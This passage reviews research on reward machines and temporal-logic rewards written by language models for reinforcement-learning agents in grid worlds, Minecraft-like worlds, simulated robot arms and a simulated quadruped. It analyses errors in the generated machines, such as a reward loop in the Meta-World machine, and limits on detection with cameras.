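The policy is π(a | s, z_u), and the agent's reward is the environment's reward plus the machine's. This is the cross-product baseline with a description in place of the machine state's label, and it uses no counterfactual replay. Similar instructions have similar embeddings z_u, so an agent that has learned to fetch a red key learns to fetch a blue one faster.

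### A generated machine and its detectors

In DoorKey, a grid task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. GPT-4o wrote a reward machine with four states, u₀ to u₃, and a person who checked it after three rounds found nothing to correct. The last column of the table lists what a physical robot would need to detect the same event.

| Event | Change of state | Reward | What the code reads | What a robot would need |
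|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the key | u₀ → u₁ | 0.2 | the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying | touch or force sensors, and a way to recognise a key |
| no longer has the key | u₁ → u₀ | −0.2 | the same record | the same sensors |
| the door is open | u₁ → u₂ | 0.3 | every cell of the grid, until it finds an open door | a view of the door, or a sensor on it |
| at the goal | u₂ → u₃ | 1.0 | the type of object in the agent's cell | a map and an estimate of its own position |

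The machine suits the task well. The penalty for dropping the key equals the reward for picking it up, so the agent gains nothing by doing both repeatedly. Once the door is open, losing the key has no effect, which is correct because the agent no longer needs it.

The detectors are simple because they read variables directly from the simulator. The prompt lists the variables that the code may read, including the agent's position, the object it is carrying and the contents of any cell. Someone has to write that list for each new environment, so a person has to supply more than a single sentence. A physical robot has no variable that records whether a door is open, and its detectors would have to keep working after training, as on the physical A1.

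*ARM-FM* includes detector code only for grid tasks. Its robot-arm tasks use a simulator that gives the exact positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, so a detector could identify an event such as "near the object" from the distance between two known points. A physical robot would have to estimate the object's position from a camera.

### Grids, a block world and a simulated arm

The clearest successes were on grids. In DoorKey, on both fixed and random maps, DQN with a generated reward machine beat plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and ReAct, in which a language model chooses each action. It was also the only method to solve three harder tasks with keys and doors.

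In another grid experiment, the researchers trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, giving it the instructions, the machine's rewards, or both. With only the instructions, its performance fell quickly as they added tasks. With only the rewards, it learned something but had no information about the current stage. With both, it still did well on ten tasks.

The largest environment was Craftium, a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. PPO with the generated reward machine consistently completed the sequence within 10 million steps, while PPO alone made little progress.

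For continuous control, the researchers used five tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. The tasks included fitting a nut onto a peg and putting a puck on a shelf. On most of them, SAC succeeded more often with the reward machine than with a reward only for success. The shelf task needed careful tuning before the arm succeeded reliably.

Meta-World comes with a detailed reward for each task, but the researchers removed it and did not use it as a baseline. They also did not compare a generated machine with a hand-written one. The arm results therefore show only that a generated machine is better than almost no guidance, not that it can replace an engineer's reward. All the results are averages over three runs, and the paper mostly plots them without giving success rates.

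### Mistakes in the generated machines

A person had to intervene in two of the four key-and-door tasks and in Meta-World. In one of the key-and-door tasks, the language model's first machine did not account for the agent dropping the key. In the other, the first machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, the arm learned to grasp the object without moving it, so a person rescaled the rewards but did not change the events.

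The researchers also had several smaller open models write machines and detectors for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but another language model did the judging, and no person corrected any of the machines.

The printed machines still contain errors. The researchers argue that a generated machine leaves the best policy unchanged if no loop in it earns a net reward and finishing is worth more than everything before it. They state that all their machines meet these conditions, but the Meta-World machine does not:

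- Approaching the object moves it from u₀ to u₁ and earns 0.2.
- Grasping the object moves it from u₁ to u₂ and earns 0.4.
- Releasing the object moves it from u₂ back to u₀ and costs 0.4.

Each round therefore earns 0.2. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0, while going straight through the machine to success earns 2.9. Discounting and the environment's own reward could still make success worth more than repeating the loop, and the paper does not report that any arm learned to grasp and release repeatedly. The person who rescaled the rewards either missed this loop or created it. Lowering the reward for the grasp in u₁ to 0.2 would stop the loop from earning a net reward.

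The Craftium machine, which nobody corrected, lists all its rewards as if every event happened in the first state. Read literally, it gives a reward only for wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the training code presumably handled the rewards differently from the printed version.

In the task with two locked doors, entering the last room earns 0.3 and puts the reward machine in its final state, so the agent can no longer earn the 1.0 for picking up the ball inside. The detector for that room checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which a comment in the code calls an "example check". This check would be wrong on a map where the room is elsewhere.

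Parac and Ardon (2026) later measured errors in the graph more systematically in *RM-VLM*. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to write machines for 12 tasks on a grid, in a three-dimensional room and with a simulated arm. They compared each machine with one written by an expert, using event sequences of up to 15 steps. The two were equivalent in 114 of 120 attempts. In the other six, the generated machine was malformed, for example because one event led to two different states. Software can catch such faults before training starts.

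Gemma's success depended heavily on the prompt. When it had to write the whole machine at once, it failed all ten attempts on each of three arm tasks whose parts the robot can complete in several orders. When it was given the expert's propositions and wrote a small machine for each part, which software then combined, it succeeded every time. The test checks the order of events but not the size of the rewards, so it would not have detected the loop in the Meta-World machine that yields a net reward.

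### Detectors that use a camera

Parac and Ardon also replaced the detector code with a model that takes images as input. They used Gemma to answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?" about recorded images, then trained a small network on its answers. They use this network while the policy runs.

In the arm scene, which has a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, Gemma's accuracy varied widely by question. It was 99.3 per cent on whether the cube was in the drawer, 98.3 per cent on whether the drawer was unlocked, 74.6 per cent on whether the drawer was open and 59.0 per cent on whether the window was fully open. Always answering "no" to the window question would have scored 63.9 per cent, because the window was open in 36.1 per cent of the images.

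The agent copes with these errors by keeping a belief over machine states, as in Prob-IRM, but with added knowledge of what is physically possible. For example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer has little effect while it is locked. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained on a fixed set of recordings.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine, labels taken as correct | Machine with belief | Machine with true labels |
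|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |

The version that treated the labels as correct also lacked the machine states for the locks, so the belief alone may not explain the whole gap. Poor labels nearly halved the success rate on the second task, which depends most on recognising a closed drawer and window. A different learning algorithm reached 92 per cent with the same labels, but it did worse on both cube tasks.

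These policies used machines and propositions written by experts, so no robot arm in the study learned from a machine that Gemma had written. Computing the belief also requires each detector's error rates, which Parac and Ardon measured against true labels from the simulator. The simulator also made perception easier by drawing the arm as transparent, whereas a physical arm would often block the camera's view of the drawer.

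### Formulas for a walking robot

A language model can also write rules for a gait, which engineers wrote by hand in earlier studies of walking robots. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 write signal temporal logic formulas for the simulated Barkour. The formulas do not form an automaton, and the models left every threshold blank. A typical formula is "the body's roll always stays below φ_max".

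Software fills in the thresholds from recordings of specialised policies, as in the group's earlier study. It then computes each formula's robustness score throughout the recordings and discards the formula if the median score is negative. This test removes rules that the specialists break more than half the time, but it cannot remove a rule that is too loose, because a rule that every robot satisfies also passes.

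The remaining formulas become a reward in the same way the engineers' rules did. Atasever and colleagues trained each policy with PPO and ran it at the same nine speeds as before. They also tested Text2Reward, in which GPT-5.5 writes the reward code directly. The table shows the results when the prompt specified a gait for each speed range.

| Source of the reward | Success at 0.3 to 1.6 m/s (%) | Success at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s (%) | Speeds with the intended gait, out of nine |
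|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' formulas | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5's formulas | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6's formulas | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5's reward code | 100 | 0 | 3 |

Success again means an average speed within 15 per cent of the command, and the researchers judged the gaits by their main contact pattern. Qwen's formulas produced the right speed at every command but the wrong gait at 1.3 metres per second and below. Only the engineers' formulas got both right at every speed.

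When the prompt specified no gait, GPT-5.5 did better than Qwen, reversing the earlier order. GPT-5.5's formulas and its reward code both succeeded at all nine speeds, while the robot with Qwen's formulas failed every run from 1.6 metres per second upwards. The paper reports only one set of formulas per model for each prompt, so another attempt might have reversed the order again. The success rates also don't measure how natural the movement looked. At 0.3 metres per second, both successful policies kept moving the legs rapidly and bounced the body up and down, which the researchers call visibly unnatural.

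The formulas could cover a period of time, but this was of little use. With Qwen's gait formulas, the success rate was 100 per cent when each score went back one step (0.02 seconds), but 27.8 per cent when it went back 30. The researchers suggest that a long window keeps penalising the robot for a past mistake, which makes it harder to learn which action caused the penalty. The best version was therefore close to an ordinary reward for the robot's current motion, with little of the memory that a reward machine provides.

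All these tests took place in simulation. The formulas use joint torques, body tilt and height, foot contacts and speed, some of which a physical robot would have to estimate. But the training software uses these values only to compute the reward. The finished policy takes the speed command, the robot's own sensor readings and a short history, so it could run on a physical Barkour without the formulas.
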